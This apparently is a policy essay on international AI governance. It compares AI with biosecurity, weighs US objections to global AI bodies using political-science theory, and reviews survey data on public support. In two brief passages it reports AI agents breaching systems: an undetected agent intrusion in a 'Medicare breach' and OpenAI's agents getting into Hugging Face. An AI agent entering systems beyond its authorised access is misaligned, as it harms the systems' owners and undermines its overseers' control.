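| United Kingdom | Government guidance of October 2024 | Nobody, because it is voluntary |
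| Industry | Common protocol of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, founded in 2009 | Member companies, by their own commitment |

The American framework required researchers with federal grants to buy only from suppliers that screen. Like the EU's AI Act, it could also influence foreign companies that wanted to keep those customers. But private buyers spending their own money could still use suppliers that didn't screen. Trump gave officials 90 days to write a stricter replacement with better enforcement, and they missed the deadline.

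The industry consortium says that its members have about 80% of the world's capacity for making genes to order, so its protocol has a wider international reach than any of the government measures. But the protocol is voluntary, and the companies that it is most important to cover, those that don't want to screen, can stay out. A legal requirement would remove the cost advantage of staying out, but only in the countries that adopted it.

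Screening is nearly a weakest-link problem, but partial coverage still helps, because someone who has to look for an unscreened supplier may give up, make a mistake or attract attention. A government also has other ways to protect its people. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) sets out a strategy for the United States that combines prevention, including screening, with early detection, tracing attacks to their source, emergency response and recovery. A government can do most of this without other governments' consent, though detection works better with information from abroad.

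### The He Jiankui case

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV, although doctors already had safer ways to prevent infection. Chinese guidelines from 2003 prohibited starting a pregnancy with such embryos, but they carried no criminal penalty. The authorities acted after the story became public, and in December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally and fined him three million yuan. By then a third child with edited genes had been born. China made implanting edited embryos a specific crime in a law that took effect in 2021.

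China had full jurisdiction over the scientist, the hospital and the laboratory. It could punish him but could not undo changes that the children may pass on to their descendants. The failure was mainly due to poor detection and weak law, so a world government with the same guidelines would have acted just as late.

It is hard for one country to ban a procedure effectively if another country allows it. American law effectively blocks trials of edited embryos, and in 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive, an American start-up working on embryo editing, had considered working in the United Arab Emirates. A small laboratory is easier to move than an AI company's large data centre. Edited genes pass only from parents to children, so a country has generations to respond to any harm, whereas it may have only weeks to respond to a virus.

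### How biology compares with AI

Biotechnology differs from AI most clearly in the number of capable actors. About 50 laboratories with the highest level of biological containment operate in more than 20 countries, and thousands of others handle less dangerous organisms. An agreement between the United States and China could cover most frontier AI development for now, but a similar agreement on biotechnology would leave out much of the world's biological research.

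AI development is also more **visible** to regulators than biological work. Training a frontier model takes a large data centre, while work with a dangerous pathogen can take place in an ordinary-looking building. Once harm occurs, the biological case may be easier to notice. A serious outbreak fills hospitals, even if doctors need weeks to identify the cause, while an intrusion by an AI agent can go unnoticed, as the Medicare breach did.

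AI can spread faster than a virus. A user can copy an open-weight model to another continent in hours, whereas a virus needs people or animals to carry it, so quarantine can slow its spread. But a virus multiplies without anyone's help, and nobody can switch it off the way a developer can switch off a model it runs on its own servers.

International institutions for biology are far older than those for AI. Nearly every state has accepted the ban on biological weapons and the duty to report outbreaks, and AI has nothing comparable. Governments also agree more about the goal in biology, since they don't openly compete to build biological weapons as they compete to build advanced AI. Even so, the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors after half a century. An AI treaty would probably start with less agreement about its purpose, although its inspectors could count chips and data centres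 more easily than biological materials.

AI and biotechnology increasingly overlap because biologists can use general-purpose AI models as tools. Some people have called for an international agreement on using AI to create biological weapons. In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, Lewis (2026) considers this idea disconnected from reality. The BWC's record gives some support to that view for agreements that would depend on proving what a scientist intended. It is less relevant to a narrower agreement, such as one requiring AI companies to test their models for dangerous biological capabilities before release.

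Governments can do some biosecurity work at home without an international agreement, including employing their own specialists. At the end of Joe Biden's presidency, about 30 specialists worked on biosecurity in the White House. Under Trump there were periods when nobody there worked on it full time, UNN reports, and by August 2026 the White House relied on a small group that included a part-time employee of a research organisation.

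## The argument that global governance ignores national interests

Trump's second administration rejects global governance of AI altogether, a stronger position than it takes on biological weapons. American officials have made five arguments against it: that international officials don't answer to voters, that rivals would capture a global body, that the leading country would lose by sharing control, that such bodies are slow and lack expertise, and that harmless dialogue would turn into control.

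### The American case since 2025

Earlier American governments took a different view. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* notes that the first Trump administration endorsed the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, in 2019 and helped found the Global Partnership on AI in 2020. The Biden administration joined the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023 and the Council of Europe's AI treaty in 2024.

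The administration set out its new position in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, complaining of "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct that promoted cultural agendas at odds with American values. It also complained that Chinese companies had tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance, as Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* reported. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control" over AI. He warned that broad overregulation would make the technology more likely to be used "for tyranny and conquest", according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*.

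The fullest statement of this argument is *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), delivered in New Delhi in February. Kratsios argued that AI governance must be local because it concerns the needs of particular people. He described international efforts as "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". He also feared that people would abandon AI as they had abandoned nuclear power, which he believed could have brought abundance.

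In the same month the UN General Assembly appointed 40 experts to a scientific panel on AI, which can publish assessments but not make rules. The Assembly had created the panel by consensus the previous August, but this time the United States asked for a recorded vote and lost by 117 to 2. Only Paraguay voted with it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. AP noted that America's allies in Europe and Asia had voted in favour, along with Russia and China. So most of the governments that voted did not think the panel threatened their national interests.

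In September 2026, Kratsios told the Security Council that a prosperous future "will not be secured by a global regulator", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. He spoke the day after Trump denounced the "globalist scheme".

The American argument is strongest when it is based on Olson's rule of fiscal equivalence, which holds that the people who bear the cost of a decision should help to make it. Kratsios said in New Delhi that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026. If a world body slowed the technology, Americans would bear much of the loss of investment, income and military strength, yet the United States has only one of the 193 votes in the General Assembly. The governments of countries that build no frontier models could vote for caution and lose little, and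 American voters could not remove them if they turned out to be too cautious.

This is a good argument against letting the General Assembly regulate AI by majority vote, but it doesn't justify leaving every decision to the US government. Olson's rule also covers the people who would suffer from an American AI accident, and most of them live in other countries.

Part of the American position would remain even if an international body were perfectly designed. In September 2026, Trump dismissed the existential threat from AI as a "hoax" (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). He told the General Assembly that the people now warning about AI had also predicted that global warming would kill everyone within 12 years (Gulf News, *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address*). A government that believes the threat is a hoax has no reason to accept limits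 from anyone. The five claims matter more for governments, perhaps including a future American one, that take the danger seriously but doubt that a global body is the answer.

### Do international officials answer to anyone?

"The American people's representatives will legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf," Kratsios told the Security Council, according to Anews' *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026), and he advised other governments to do the same for their own people. This position reflects an old worry about democracy. The political scientist Robert Dahl argued in 1999 that international organisations are not democratic and probably can't become so. Even in established democracies, he argued, voters have little control over foreign policy because few of them follow it closely. They would have even less control over a global body, because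 each person's vote counts for less in a larger population and a more varied population finds it harder to agree on its common interest.

Population figures support Dahl's point. A member of the US House of Representatives represents about 760,000 people. In a world parliament with 500 seats, each member would represent about 16 million, and Americans would elect about 20 of the 500. Dahl still thought that some international organisations might be worth the loss of democratic control, so long as people counted it as a loss and didn't pretend that the organisations were democratic.

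Andrew Moravcsik, another political scientist, replied in 2004 that critics were comparing international bodies with an ideal that no national government meets. Democracies let unelected central bankers set interest rates and unelected judges strike down laws, usually because the task needs expertise or because politicians would be tempted to abuse the power. The tasks that states delegate to international bodies are mostly similar, and elected governments still appoint those bodies' leaders and control their budgets. By this standard, an international AI inspectorate would be no less democratic than a national agency that certifies aircraft.

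The US Congress, however, can abolish or redirect an American agency with an ordinary law, whereas changing an international agency's mandate requires the consent of other governments. If they refuse, the United States has to put up with the agency or leave. Moravcsik's comparison therefore works better for agencies with narrow technical tasks, whose mandates seldom need changing, than for a body that decides how much risk humanity should accept in return for faster medical progress.

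In 2009 Moravcsik, Robert Keohane and Stephen Macedo went further and argued that international institutions can improve democracy at home by restraining special interests, protecting minorities and giving the public better information. A trade agreement, for example, can help a government resist an industry that wants protection at consumers' expense. AI companies lobby governments too, and a company that could weaken a national law might find it harder to weaken a rule that many countries had agreed on.

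Erik Gartzke and Megumi Naoi objected in 2011 that international bodies are political arenas like any other, and that interest groups lobby them too. The Security Council meeting of September 2026 offers evidence for both sides. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Council that the most important decisions about AI could not be made "by labs in San Francisco alone", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for common testing standards and international incident reports, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Both companies were asking governments for oversight, but they were also advising on rules that their smaller competitors would have to follow. Kratsios's complaint that a focus on speculative risks "entrenches incumbents" applies here, although companies can shape national laws in the same way.

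The argument from accountability also leaves out foreigners, such as the Australians who had no vote on the rules for OpenAI's testing. Americans likewise have no vote when a foreign government decides how carefully its laboratories must work. Nonzero's *Trump’s Dangerous AI Nationalism* objected to Kratsios's 2025 speech on these grounds, saying that he had not explained how sovereignty would protect Americans from a pandemic engineered abroad with AI. Under a treaty, each electorate would give up some control over its own country's laboratories and gain some control over other countries' laboratories. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much control the treaty takes, so the argument has some force against every global body but much more against a powerful one.

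### Could rivals capture a global body?

Lauren Lovelace, the American delegate in the vote on the UN panel, said the United States would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies that may be influenced by authoritarian regimes". The harm that influence could do depends on what each body can decide and how it votes.

The panel has two Chinese members, one Russian and two Americans, all serving in a personal capacity. Even if the Chinese and Russian members persuaded the other 37, the United States would have no duty to follow the panel's conclusions. But if a body had binding powers and gave each country one vote, a majority could impose rules on the United States that it had voted against, just as a majority overrode its vote against the panel.

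States have found ways to keep international bodies from ignoring their interests. The United States has a veto in the Security Council. In the International Monetary Fund, votes depend roughly on economic size, and the United States can block the most important decisions with about 16.5% of the votes because they require 85%. An AI body could adopt either rule, but China would be unlikely to join without the same protection, and then neither country could use the body against the other. The body could still apply limits that both had accepted in advance, but it couldn't respond to a new danger if either objected.

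The American complaint is strongest on the point that rivals can gain influence without any binding vote. In October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17 against debating a report by the UN human rights office on China's treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Technical standards are voluntary, but governments that lack their own experts often adopt them as policy, so whoever drafts a standard for facial recognition may affect how the technology is used in many countries.

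Staying away does not reduce this influence, however. Chinese companies had proposed facial recognition standards at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, but in 2022 the American candidate to lead it beat a Russian by 139 votes to 25. According to AP, the agency was one of three bodies that reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for the AI panel, so an American was running one of the organisations involved in the selection that Lovelace called "non-transparent". CSIS notes that the AI Action Plan aimed to counter Chinese influence in international bodies, whereas Kratsios wanted to minimise the role of those bodies altogether. CSIS expects China to fill the space that the United States leaves.

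Ukraine had a more specific objection. It abstained because it saw a possible conflict of interest in the Russian panel member's close links with Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on all 40 names together, so Ukraine could not oppose one without opposing the rest. Separate votes would have solved this, but they might also have let governments veto independent scientists they disliked. Britain suggested that the panel publish its procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements, which would at least let outsiders see if one member had distorted a conclusion.

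### What the leader would lose

After meeting Xi Jinping in September 2026, Trump explained why he didn't want deeper cooperation on AI: "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot," The Irish Times reported. International relations scholars have studied this reasoning since the 1980s as the problem of relative gains.

A state that cares about absolute gains asks only whether an agreement makes it better off. A state that cares about relative gains also asks whether its rival gains more, because the rival might later use the advantage against it. Joseph Grieco expressed this in 1988 as

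*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*),

where *U* is how much the state values the agreement, *V* is its own gain, *W* is its partner's gain and *k* is how much it minds a gap between them. Suppose that an agreement is worth 4 to the United States and 6 to China. If *k* is 1, the United States values it at 4 − 2 = 2 and accepts. If *k* is 3, it values the agreement at 4 − 6 = −2 and refuses, even though it would be better off in absolute terms.

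Duncan Snidal showed in 1991 that concern about relative gains fades quickly as the number of rivals grows. If the United States had ten equal rivals and made the same agreement with just one of them, the average rival would gain 0.6 and the United States would gain 4, so it would move ahead of its rivals as a group. Snidal's result doesn't help much in AI at present, because there are only two leading countries, and concern about relative gains is most likely to prevent an agreement when there are only two rivals.

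In the same year Robert Powell argued that states care about relative gains when a rival could turn its advantage into military force without unacceptable losses. When war would be too destructive to be worth fighting, a rival's larger gain is much less threatening. So the strength of Trump's argument depends partly on how useful advanced AI is as a weapon. If it could disable an opponent's nuclear forces, even a small lead would be worth guarding. If it mostly makes both economies richer while nuclear deterrence holds, the United States can accept an agreement that benefits China somewhat more. Nobody knows yet which is closer to the truth.

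Grieco's formula can be adapted to a safety agreement. Say that both countries gain *B* because a catastrophe becomes less likely, while the leader gives up *c* of its lead and the other country gains *c*. The leader's own gain is then *B* − *c*, its rival's is *B* + *c*, and the gap is 2*c*. The leader values the agreement at *B* − *c* − 2*kc*, so it should accept when

*B* > (1 + 2*k*)*c*.

With *k* at 3, the safety benefit has to be more than seven times the lead given up. That is hard to achieve with a joint laboratory, in which the leader would reveal most of what it knows, but easy with a hotline, which reveals almost nothing. Trump's decision to accept the hotline and refuse to "integrate" is therefore consistent, but we can infer little from it about agreements in between, such as common tests that each country runs on its own models. Such tests might slow the leader first, because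 its models would reach a dangerous level first, but they needn't reveal how the models work.

Leading in AI also exposes a country to accidents. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face, another American company, and no lead over China could have prevented that. The United States can deal with much of this danger through its own laws. It needs an international agreement to address accidents that start abroad, and it also needs one if fear of being overtaken stops it from regulating its own companies.

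### Slowness and expertise

Critics can point to the UN's slow progress on AI. An advisory body recommended a scientific panel in September 2024, and the General Assembly approved it in August 2025 and appointed its members in February 2026. Governments therefore took 17 months to set up a panel that has no powers. Stimson Center's *AI on the agenda* notes that many of the UN's procedures date from the era of telegrams.

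National legislatures are also slow, and Kratsios was referring to future laws when he said that Americans' representatives "will legislate". International agreements usually take even longer. Governments can move fast when they are frightened. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, they negotiated and adopted a treaty on early warning of such accidents within five months. But they acted after the accident, which would be too late for a danger that could be irreversible.

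States can speed up later decisions if they agree on a procedure beforehand. At the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, many changes to technical safety rules take effect on a fixed date unless enough members object. AI testing standards could work the same way, but some governments would then be bound by rules they never actively approved, which strengthens the complaint about accountability. Vetoes protect members from their rivals but slow decisions for everyone. Critics can fairly make all these complaints about different bodies, but no single design can satisfy all of them.

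Any body that has to test frontier models faces a serious lack of expertise. The people who understand those models best work for the companies that build them, and the UN can't match what those companies pay. National governments can't either, although some already employ capable teams. Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States had worked with frontier companies on testing new capabilities. According to Hürriyet Daily News, he advised other countries to develop their own expertise and institutions and to share best practices.

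That advice is sensible for Japan or France, but most countries can't afford a team able to test a frontier model, and even a good team would need access from the developer. Kratsios himself said in New Delhi that developing countries lacked the technical sophistication to deploy AI effectively, and testing it is harder than deploying it. Those countries would get more from one shared laboratory than from 150 weak national ones. The United States has less need of a shared laboratory, but for smaller countries the shortage of experts is a reason to want an international body, provided that it can hire good people and persuade developers to cooperate.

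### From dialogue to control

Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* praised Kratsios for telling the Security Council in a 2025 speech that there was no way the UN would dictate to the United States on AI. Amandeep Gill, the UN's envoy for digital and emerging technologies, replied that regulation belongs to sovereign jurisdictions and that the UN offers platforms for cooperation, according to *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*, an NBC News story. Gill's description is accurate for now, but Kratsios fears what those platforms might become.

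Recent events partly support that fear. Within three years of the non-binding Bletchley declaration, the UN had a panel and an annual dialogue on AI, and 22 leaders were calling for a standing institution. But governments had to agree at each stage, and none of these steps has given anyone the power to bind a state.

Liesbet Hooghe, Gary Marks and colleagues measured the authority of 76 international organisations between 1950 and 2010 and found that states had, on average, delegated more to them over time. Most such growth happens when governments choose it by signing a new agreement. The worrying cases are those in which a body expands its own power. In the 1960s, for example, the European Court of Justice ruled that European law overrides conflicting national law, although the founding treaty did not say so and no parliament had voted on it.

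A powerful state can disable an international body that it thinks has exceeded its mandate. The United States complained for years that the World Trade Organization's appeal judges were inventing duties that members had never accepted. From 2017 it blocked every new appointment, and in December 2019 the appeal body no longer had enough judges to hear cases. Small countries can't stop a body that easily, so Paraguay has more reason than the United States to fear that an international body will drift beyond what its members agreed to, although the United States has raised this fear the most.

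Many international bodies shrink or stagnate instead. Julia Gray examined 70 international economic organisations in 2018 and found that only about half were functioning properly. She called many of the rest zombies because they still existed but achieved little. The Biological Weapons Convention never acquired inspectors. Judging by this record, an AI body without courts or binding votes is more likely to become useless than too strong. Governments can reduce the remaining risk by defining its powers narrowly, requiring parliaments to approve any new ones, and making the treaty expire unless members renew it.

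The fear of tyranny is harder to assess because Kratsios has described the danger only in general terms. One possibility is that an international body itself becomes oppressive. Bostrom took this seriously for a world government with universal surveillance, but a body could oppress people in that way only if it had its own means of coercion and its members could not leave. A panel that writes reports meets neither condition. An inspectorate for large data centres would come closer but still fall far short.

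Kratsios may also mean that safety rules concentrate power. If only a few companies could afford a licence to build advanced AI, whoever controlled those companies would control the technology. This is plausible, and a good reason to exempt small developers from expensive rules. But AI development is already concentrated without any global rules, and national control also has dangers. Roytburg reported that when Trump dismissed Amodei's warnings in September 2026, he wrote that his administration already had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, and he named Amodei. An international body might make it harder for a single government to abuse its power, because outsiders could see what the government was doing if it let them in.

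### Rodrik's trilemma

More generally, the economist Dani Rodrik has argued since 2000 that a country can have any two of deep economic integration, national sovereignty and democracy, but can't fully combine all three. He uses "deep integration" to mean markets so open that differences between national laws no longer hinder trade or investment.

| What a country keeps | What it gives up | Closest example |
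|---|---|---|
| Integration and sovereignty | Democracy, because voters can't choose policies that would drive investors away | The gold standard before 1914 |
| Integration and democracy | Sovereignty, because elections and laws move up to a federation | The states of the United States |
| Sovereignty and democracy | Deep integration, because each country keeps its own rules and some barriers | World trade in the decades after 1945 |

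The trade-off is probably less strict in practice than in the theory. In 2020, Joshua Aizenman and Hiro Ito tested it with data from many countries. They found mainly a trade-off between integration and sovereignty in industrialised countries, while in developing countries all three were in tension.

The trilemma applies to some proposals for AI. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, listed aligning national rules and reducing barriers among the goals of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to CSIS. If governments agreed to accept one another's approval of hiring software, a country whose voters wanted a stricter test for bias would have to give up that test or break the agreement. The agreement would make trade cheaper, but a democracy could reasonably decide that this isn't worth losing the stricter test.

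Safety rules against catastrophe mostly have another purpose. A rule that companies must test models for biological-weapons capability before release sets a minimum, and any country may require more. A country that chooses to trade less can still be affected by a pandemic that starts elsewhere, so the option in the last row of the table, keeping sovereignty and democracy by accepting less integration, isn't fully available here. Rodrik himself wrote in 2020 that global rules are justified to provide true global public goods and to restrain policies that enrich one country by harming others. He thought most other demands for global governance concerned failures that countries should fix at home. On that view, global rules to prevent engineered pandemics would be justified, but common rules on hiring software would not.

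The trilemma also applies to the alternative that the United States offers. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes a programme to help countries adopt American AI systems through loans, Peace Corps technical volunteers and a new World Bank fund. Kratsios promised partners sovereign infrastructure under their own control, but CSIS says the underlying executive order aims for global adoption of American technologies, standards and governance models. A country that ran its hospitals and tax office on American models and chips would be deeply integrated and still formally sovereign, as in the first row of the table. Its voters might find it too risky to support an AI law that Washington disliked. Many countries will accept that because the technology is good and the alternatives are Chinese systems or weaker ones, but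 the arrangement doesn't clearly give them more self-determination than a treaty they helped to write would.

### Which designs the objections count against

Every global body is distant from voters and negotiates slowly, whatever its design. The objections about capture, the leading country's losses and expanding mandates depend on which powers states hand over.

| Design | What happens to a member that disagrees | Objections with most force |
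|---|---|---|
| Scientists who publish assessments | It can ignore them | Influence over the choice of experts |
| Governments that warn each other of incidents | It can say less, though others may notice | Few, beyond the risk of revealing secrets |
| Inspectors who check a limit fixed by treaty | It can refuse to join, or leave after notice | The leader's losses, leaked secrets and a shortage of experts |
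| An agency that makes new binding rules by majority vote | It must comply or leave | All five claims |

The American arguments are convincing against the agency in the last row, at least while its members include governments as hostile to one another as those of the United States and China. They are weak against the first two designs. Lovelace's warning about ceding authority doesn't apply to the panel she was voting against, since nobody had ceded any to it. The hardest case is the inspectorate. Its inspectors couldn't impose a rule that a member had not accepted, which answers much of the complaint about accountability. Whether the leader should accept the inspectorate depends on how much it would lose under the limit, how well inspectors could protect secrets and how likely a catastrophe is without it. Governments can't settle that by appealing to sovereignty, because signing such a treaty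 would itself be an exercise of sovereignty.

### What the United States still accepts

The American position leaves room for a good deal of cooperation. According to dpa-AFX, Kratsios said at the Security Council in September 2026 that the United States was committed to diplomacy on emerging technology but not to new global governance structures. At the summit in New Delhi, he said he hoped for bilateral diplomacy and announced an industry-led American initiative on standards for AI agents.

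The US government is also willing to work with "like-minded nations", a phrase from the AI Action Plan and Lovelace's speech. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, said the administration was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies" but was discussing with other countries how to coordinate on cyberattacks, physical infrastructure and deepfakes. Nextgov reported that the administration had not yet decided how to proceed. The administration is already working with partners through Pax Silica to make AI and semiconductor supply chains less dependent on China.

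These arrangements suit problems that friendly countries can solve among themselves, such as protecting power grids or securing chip supplies. China is outside the like-minded group, and its hotline with Washington carries only warnings. The United States has not accepted any arrangement that would limit what American and Chinese companies may build.

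## Whether the public thinks international bodies are out of touch

American officials present their opposition to global bodies as a defence of ordinary people against distant officials. Surveys can show whether ordinary people agree, but they measure legitimacy in only one sense, which is whether people believe a body has the right to exercise its authority. In the normative sense, a body is legitimate if it really has that right, whatever people think. Voters may distrust a court that judges fairly, or admire an agency whose powers no parliament approved. Polls can therefore help predict how much resistance an AI agency would meet, but they cannot settle the dispute between Dahl and Moravcsik about whether international officials answer to voters well enough.

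### Opinion of the United Nations

In most countries surveyed, more people like the UN than dislike it. *Many across 37 countries view the UN favorably* (Fagan and Armeli, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 45,658 adults between February and May 2026. In the median country, 55% had a favourable opinion of the UN and 37% an unfavourable one. The favourable share ranged from 74% in Sweden to 18% in Israel, and was 20% in the West Bank and East Jerusalem. People there are unlikely to have the same complaint as most Israelis, and some people who dislike the UN may want it to do more.

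Opinion has worsened recently. Pew found that the share of people with a favourable view had fallen in ten countries since it last asked, and had risen only in Sri Lanka. In Nigeria it dropped from 80% to 63% in a year. *Legitimacy and Communication in Global Governance* (Dellmuth and Tallberg, 2023) found no general decline over a longer period in citizens' belief that international organisations are legitimate. The latest falls could be the start of such a decline, but one or two years of data aren't enough to tell.

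In the United States, 54% had a favourable opinion of the UN in 2026, down 3 points from a year earlier. The figure was 76% among liberals and 35% among conservatives. In Pew's 2025 survey, 77% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans had a favourable opinion, counting people who lean towards each party, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs. Napolitan News Service (2026) found a smaller gap among 1,000 registered voters in April 2026, with 73% of Democrats and 44% of Republicans favourable.

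Voters can view the UN favorably without wanting its laws to override their own. Those in the same April survey were fairly evenly divided on whether the UN supports America's interests (41%) or opposes them (35%). But if the UN adopted a law contrary to American law and the Constitution, 70% wanted the country to follow its own law and only 17% disagreed, Napolitan News Service reported. Even among Democrats, 57% wanted to follow American law. The question was close to leading, since few people would rank a foreign law above their own constitution. It also doesn't cover treaties that the Senate has approved, which become part of American law. The result is therefore a problem mainly for an agency that could impose new rules on its members.

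### The gap between elites and citizens

Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte, Jonas Tallberg and Soetkin Verhaegen tested whether elites have more confidence in international organisations than the public does. In surveys between 2017 and 2019, nearly 8,900 citizens of Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia and the United States rated their confidence in six bodies, including the UN and the WHO, from 0 (none) to 3 (a great deal). The researchers put the same question to 599 people in leading positions in politics, government, business, the media, research and civil society. Citizens averaged 1.4 and elites 1.8. The gap was widest for the UN, at 0.6.

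The critics are therefore right that the people who run global governance trust it more than other people do. But these elites were also 0.4 points more confident than citizens in their own national governments, and trust in domestic institutions helped to explain the gap in trust in global governance in nearly every setting studied. Much of the divide seems to be between people who trust institutions in general and people who don't, so moving a power from an international body to a national government would not avoid it.

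The gap was reversed in the Philippines, where citizens were slightly more confident than elites. The elite sample was not random, because nobody has a complete list of a country's elites to draw from. The interviews also took place before the COVID-19 pandemic and before AI became a major political issue.

### What makes people accept an international body

Reformers disagree about whether an international body wins support by deciding fairly or by getting results. In an experiment in four countries, published in 2019, Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg varied descriptions of international bodies' procedures and results. Both affected how legitimate people thought a body was. More of a body's qualities affected these judgments when it dealt with the economy than when it dealt with climate change. Good results alone probably wouldn't make up for secretive procedures at an AI agency, though the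 experiment didn't cover AI.

Farsan Ghassim and Markus Pauli asked more than 42,000 people in 17 countries about a much more extreme idea, a world government. Support was higher when the description made the government democratic and confined it to global problems, and more people then favoured it than opposed it in nearly every country. The main exception was the United States. The "globalist scheme" that Trump denounces thus has fairly broad support abroad, at least as an abstract idea with no taxes attached.

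### Surveys on international AI rules

In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. The proposals varied at random in three ways:

- the purpose was to strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation;
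- either government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules;
- the rules would apply at either the "national level" or the "international level".

The proposals' features varied at random, so the difference in how often people chose international and national proposals measures the effect of the level of government alone. People chose international proposals about 3 percentage points more often. A safety goal made a difference of 12 points, so people cared much more about a rule's purpose than about which level of government made it.

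The small average also hides differences between countries. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international rules. Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference, so support for international rules was missing in the two countries whose agreement matters most. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people's views follow their country's competitive position, as they do on trade.

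The experiment found no significant difference between elites and other people over national or international rules. It defined elites as people with a good education, a high income and a professional or managerial job, a far larger group than the leaders in the earlier study. The preprint still suggests that support for international AI rules is not confined to the well-off.

In March and April 2025, researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, asked 2,000 American adults about increasingly capable AI systems: "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026, *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*). The most common answer was "none of the above". Among people who chose a definite option, more than half picked a multinational or a public-private partnership.

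Sargent and colleagues take this as a sign that Americans trust international bodies. That reading is generous, because a public-private partnership could consist of the Pentagon and OpenAI. The researchers also treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, but some respondents may have meant that they trusted nobody.

A survey of Americans by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group, found that international scientific organisations were among the top three choices to decide how AI develops, along with national regulators and independent scientific organisations. AI companies came fourth. Americans seem comfortable with international scientists, but they may feel differently about an intergovernmental agency with power over American companies.

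### Does support survive the costs?

The most demanding test is a survey question on a proposed treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes the full questionnaire, which 1,202 American adults answered that summer. Treaty members would disclose how they used AI in weapons and let a UN agency inspect them. Respondents read arguments on both sides before deciding. One opposing argument was that countries and terrorist groups that stayed outside the treaty or cheated on it would gain an advantage. It ended with the sentence, "We should not tie our arm behind our back."

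Sixty percent of respondents found this argument convincing. At the end of the survey, 74% still wanted the United States to work for the treaty, including 75% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats. Since 60% and 74% add up to 134%, at least 34% of respondents both found the argument convincing and supported the treaty. UN inspections didn't put off most Republicans either. The University of Maryland, which ran both surveys, reported 81% support in 2024, so the majority had shrunk a little but remained large.

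A ban on killer robots may be an easier idea to support than limits on the general-purpose models that people use at work. Polls on those models have asked about losing the national lead, but usually in connection with American rules:

- According to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, most voters in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if the lead might pass to China. More Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it.
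- In a Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters favoured careful development and 2 in 10 preferred speed to stay ahead of countries like China, as Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reported. They didn't agree on who should do the regulating.

These majorities might be larger for an agreement that slowed China too, because the United States would give up less of its lead, or smaller, because voters would have to believe that China was complying. In an older poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, 74% of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep an agreement limiting AI. Such distrust is a reason to insist on inspections, but it could also lead people to reject an agreement altogether.

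In the RAND survey, each extra point of concern about Chinese leadership, on a ten-point scale, raised the odds of choosing the US government over "none of the above" by about 14%, but had no clear effect on the odds of choosing a multinational partnership. Li (2026), in *Public Trust in Global AI Governance*, also found that geopolitical competition shapes whom people trust with AI. But people who supported international cooperation and thought AI was good for society trusted even rivals more.

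Americans may also care less about leading in AI than their government does. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead, including 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats. 12% thought the country was ahead of China, while 36% thought China was ahead. Few voters seem to share Trump's view that the United States is "leading by a lot", which he gave as his reason for not integrating.

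Small changes in a question's wording can affect the answers as much as its substance. In *The AI Safety Majority*, a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, support for federal oversight of AI ranged from 59% to 78% across eight ways of asking. None of these surveys asked Americans whether they would accept a treaty that limited frontier AI, put foreign inspectors in American data centres and included China, though a campaign against such a treaty would mention all three.

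### Four explanations of the backlash

Scholars have offered four main explanations for hostility towards international bodies. These lead to different predictions about who will be most hostile, and to which bodies.

| Explanation | Who should be most hostile | Likeliest targets |
|---|---|---|
| Economic losses | Workers and regions harmed by trade | Trade and financial bodies |
| Cultural identity | People who identify only with their own nation | Bodies that affect borders or national culture |
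| Growing authority | People subject to decisions they never agreed to | The most powerful bodies |
| Leaders' cues | Supporters of politicians who attack a body | Whichever bodies those politicians choose |

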